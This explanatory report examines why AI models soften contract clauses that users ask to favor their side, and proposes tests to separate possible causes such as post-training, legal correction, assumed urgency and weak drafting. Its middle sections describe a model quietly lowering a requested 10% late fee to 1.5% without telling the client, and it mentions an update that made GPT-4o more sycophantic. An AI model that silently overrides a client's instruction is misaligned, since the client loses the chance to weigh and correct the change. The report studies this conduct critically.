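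Comparing models from different developers gives weaker evidence. Arbel and Hoffman's six models tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.54 between pairs of models' errors. Shared training text could explain that, but developers may also train their models toward similar behavior.

### Training that rewards balance or caution

After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further to behave as an assistant, a stage called post-training. Anthropic describes this stage as refining the character users interact with. If the people who rate answers during post-training prefer contracts that look fair, the model could learn to write fair contracts even for users who ask for an advantage.

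OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should exercise judgment "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight." Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that objectivity is the default, but users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective. Asking for a vendor-favorable clause appears to count as such a request.

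Care, one of the Spec's five values, gives a model a reason to consider the other party's interests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following professional norms. Attending to those affected might lead a model to protect the customer, but a lawyer's professional norm is to seek an advantage for the client, which is a reason to write the firm clause. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously."

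Anthropic guides its Claude models with a written "constitution" of principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. That emphasis probably leaves more to the model's judgment, so it doesn't settle how Claude should treat the other side of a contract.

This guidance isn't evidence of what causes softening, because models don't always behave as their developers intend. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' guidelines, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's guidance. A document from October 2026 also can't explain a letter or clause that a model wrote in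 2025.

A better test compares a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the same model after post-training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the tester could give both versions the opening lines of a contract headed "Standard Terms, prepared by counsel for Vendor" and let them continue. If the base model's liability clause scores +5 and the trained model's scores +2, post-training probably made the draft milder. If both score +2, the mildness was there before post-training. The result would directly apply only to continuing a document, which isn't quite the same as answering a request. Developers rarely release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders would have to run this test on open-weight models.

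Developers can also look for the cause in post-training. Many use a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the main model learns to produce the higher-scoring ones. If the reward model scores a balanced clause higher than the firm clause requested in the prompt, training will push the main model toward softening.

Testers who have access only to the finished model can ask it for other one-sided documents, such as an advertisement or a speech for one side of a debate. A general habit of caution should make those milder too, but a tendency to follow common contract wording should not. Testers can also change the other party from a large retailer to a shopkeeper with no lawyer and keep the rest of the deal the same. If the softening increases, the model may be protecting the weaker party.

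### Correcting a request the law won't support

One task in Guo and colleagues' study called for a 10% late fee under New York law. New York courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. The AI response included the fee as requested, with a warning that it might be unenforceable.

Suppose the vendor's monthly invoice is $5,000, so a 10% late fee is $500. A vendor who gets the 10% clause with a warning can keep it, lower the fee, or ask a lawyer whether the costs of late payment justify it. If the model writes 1.5% instead, the fee is only $75, and the vendor doesn't learn that the figure changed or that the law was the reason.

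The silent change can help a vendor who ignores warnings, because a court is more likely to enforce the resulting fee. But the model may be wrong about the law, and the client has no reason to check a change that nobody mentioned.

To find out whether the law explains a milder clause, the tester can ask for late fees of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. A model correcting for the law should copy the requested fee up to some limit and reduce anything higher. A model drawn toward common wording should also raise the 1% fee if the usual rate is higher. The tester can then choose a governing law under which lawyers agree that 10% is valid. If the model still lowers a 10% fee, legal correction isn't the reason, unless the model has that law wrong. Asking the model in a separate conversation whether the fee is enforceable would help detect that error.

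The law doesn't justify most of the concessions in the scoring example. For instance, no general rule of contract law requires a vendor to cap a business customer's liability just because it caps its own.

### Assuming the client wants a quick deal

A model may interpret "favorable" as a request for a clause that the customer on the other side will sign this week, and so leave out terms that the customer would dispute.

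OpenAI's guidance allows some inference of this kind. In an example Infobae describes, a model helping someone compare job offers may rely on a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. In a passage thezvi quotes, the Spec also warns against treating a prediction about the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". By that standard, a model that predicts the vendor will prefer a quick signature should write the firm clause and offer a milder alternative, or at least state its assumption.

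The tester can add one of three sentences to otherwise identical requests:

- "We can wait months for the right terms."
- "We need to sign by Friday."
- "This clause matters a great deal to us."

The third is a control, because any extra sentence might make the model take more care. If "we can wait months" closes most of the gap and the control doesn't, the model was probably already assuming some urgency, so "we need to sign by Friday" should change the draft very little.

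### Missing what matters

A model may also try to follow the instruction and fail. For example, it may leave "defend" out of a customer's indemnity because it doesn't recognize what the word adds. A similar failure may explain part of the acceptance bias in tests of redlining.

A model that drafts poorly should make some drafts too mild and others too aggressive. In an early example, Radiant Law, a commercial contracts firm, asked GPT-4 for a two-way confidentiality agreement in five separate sessions, and at least two of the drafts protected only one party. A preference for balance can't explain that result, though five drafts from an old model are very little evidence.

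But the mistakes may not cancel out, because leaving out a protection usually hurts the client who needed it. If the model omits the vendor's liability cap, the law doesn't supply one. A tester should therefore count missing protections separately from added concessions. We would expect poor drafting to omit protections, but a carefully worded indemnity for the other side needs another explanation.

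The tester can also show the model its own clause beside the lawyer's, without saying who wrote which, and ask which better protects the vendor. If it nearly always picks the lawyer's, it can recognize a stronger position than the one it wrote. The tester can then repeat the original request with a list of the eight terms to cover, without saying what position to take on them. A much smaller gap between the model's draft and the lawyer's would mean that the model could protect the vendor once it was told which terms to cover.

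Comparing an older model with a newer one from the same developer is less conclusive. The gap may shrink because the new model drafts better, or because the developer changed its post-training.

### When two causes act together

More than one explanation can be true of the same draft. Suppose a tester runs the vendor's request with and without the list of terms, and with and without the sentence "We can wait months for the right terms." These invented results show the softening gap in each case:

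| | Timing not mentioned | "We can wait months" |
|---|---|---|
| No list of terms | 3 points | 2.5 points |
| List of terms | 2 points | 0.5 points |

The list closes one point of the gap when the request doesn't mention timing, but two points when the vendor can wait. Perhaps the list prompts the model to consider the carve-outs, but the model removes them only when it no longer predicts that the customer will object. So there is no single correct figure for how much of the original gap came from poor drafting. A tester who tried only the list would put it at one point and might wrongly attribute the other two to training. Even with both changes, half a point of the gap remains unexplained.

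Asking the model why it wrote a milder clause is easier than running an experiment but much less reliable. Radiant Law warned that the reasons GPT-4 gives may look good without supporting its answer. A tester can use the model's explanation to choose what to change in the next experiment, then check whether the draft changes as the explanation implies.

### Firm and reasonable first drafts

A milder draft may not be worse for the client, even when a tester knows what caused it. One reason to prefer a firm first draft is that the other side may not negotiate. Consumers usually accept a company's standard terms as written, so the first draft becomes the contract. A firm draft also gives the client something to trade if the other side does negotiate. A vendor that opens with a cap of three months' fees can agree to six in return for something else, but if it opens with six, it gets nothing for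 that concession.

The opening position may also affect what the other side considers normal. Radiant Law, which argues for reasonable contracts, lists anchoring as a human weakness, meaning that people tend to stay close to the first figure they see. Badawi and de Fontenay's merger study only partly supports this.

The case for a reasonable draft is that an aggressive one takes longer to agree and may annoy a customer the vendor wants to keep. Radiant Law reports that a single unreasonable clause in a template made negotiations take over four times longer. In its view, negotiators spend too much time on liability and termination, and too little on whether the supplier can deliver what the customer needs.

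Radiant Law's figure comes from one brief account that doesn't identify the clause or give the number of deals and their normal length, so readers can't tell whether something else slowed the negotiations. The firm also sells contracting services and has published a book on closing contracts quickly. It calls the clause unnecessary as well as unreasonable, so removing it did the client little or no harm. Deciding whether to remove an aggressive clause is harder when the clause would protect the client from a serious loss.

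For the hypothetical vendor, with a 2% annual chance of a data leak, the lawyer's draft was worth $22,550 a year more than the model's. Suppose the model's draft would take two weeks to sign and the lawyer's eight. The fees for the six extra weeks come to about $6,900. If the vendor loses those fees for good, the lawyer's draft is worth the delay in the first year only if more than about 31% of its extra value remains after negotiation.

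If the chance of a leak is 0.2%, the firm draft's extra value falls to $6,620. The vendor would then lose money in the first year even if the customer eventually accepted every term. The firm draft is a better choice if the contract runs for several years or the delay only postpones the fees, and a worse one once the vendor counts its legal costs and the risk that the customer will go elsewhere.

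These reasons may lead a client to choose a reasonable draft, but they don't justify a model in making that choice without telling the client. A vendor that needs to sign quickly can ask for terms the customer will accept. A vendor that asks for a firm draft and isn't told it received a mild one may think it still has room to compromise, and then concede more.

### What a favorability score leaves out

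A favorability score describes the text of a draft. It doesn't measure the terms the parties eventually sign, how long they take to sign, or whether they later have a dispute. If a customer negotiated a lawyer's +6 draft down to +2 but would have signed the model's +3 draft unchanged, the vendor would have done better with the milder draft. But the customer might also negotiate the +3 draft down to zero, and no score of the opening draft can predict which will happen.

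A vendor that signs many similar contracts could measure these outcomes by randomly sending each new customer either a firm or a mild draft. It would then record the days to signature and score the signed contract using the same list of terms and baseline as for the first draft.

The vendor would also have to count the deals that failed. Suppose 60 of 100 customers sign after receiving the firm draft, at an average score of +4, and 90 of 100 sign after receiving the mild one, at +3. The signed contracts alone make the firm draft look better, but it lost the vendor 30 more customers.

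Disputes would take much longer to study. If 1% of contracts led to a dispute each year, 100 signed contracts in each group would produce about one dispute per group in the first year. The vendor would need thousands of contracts, or many years, to learn which draft leads to more disputes.
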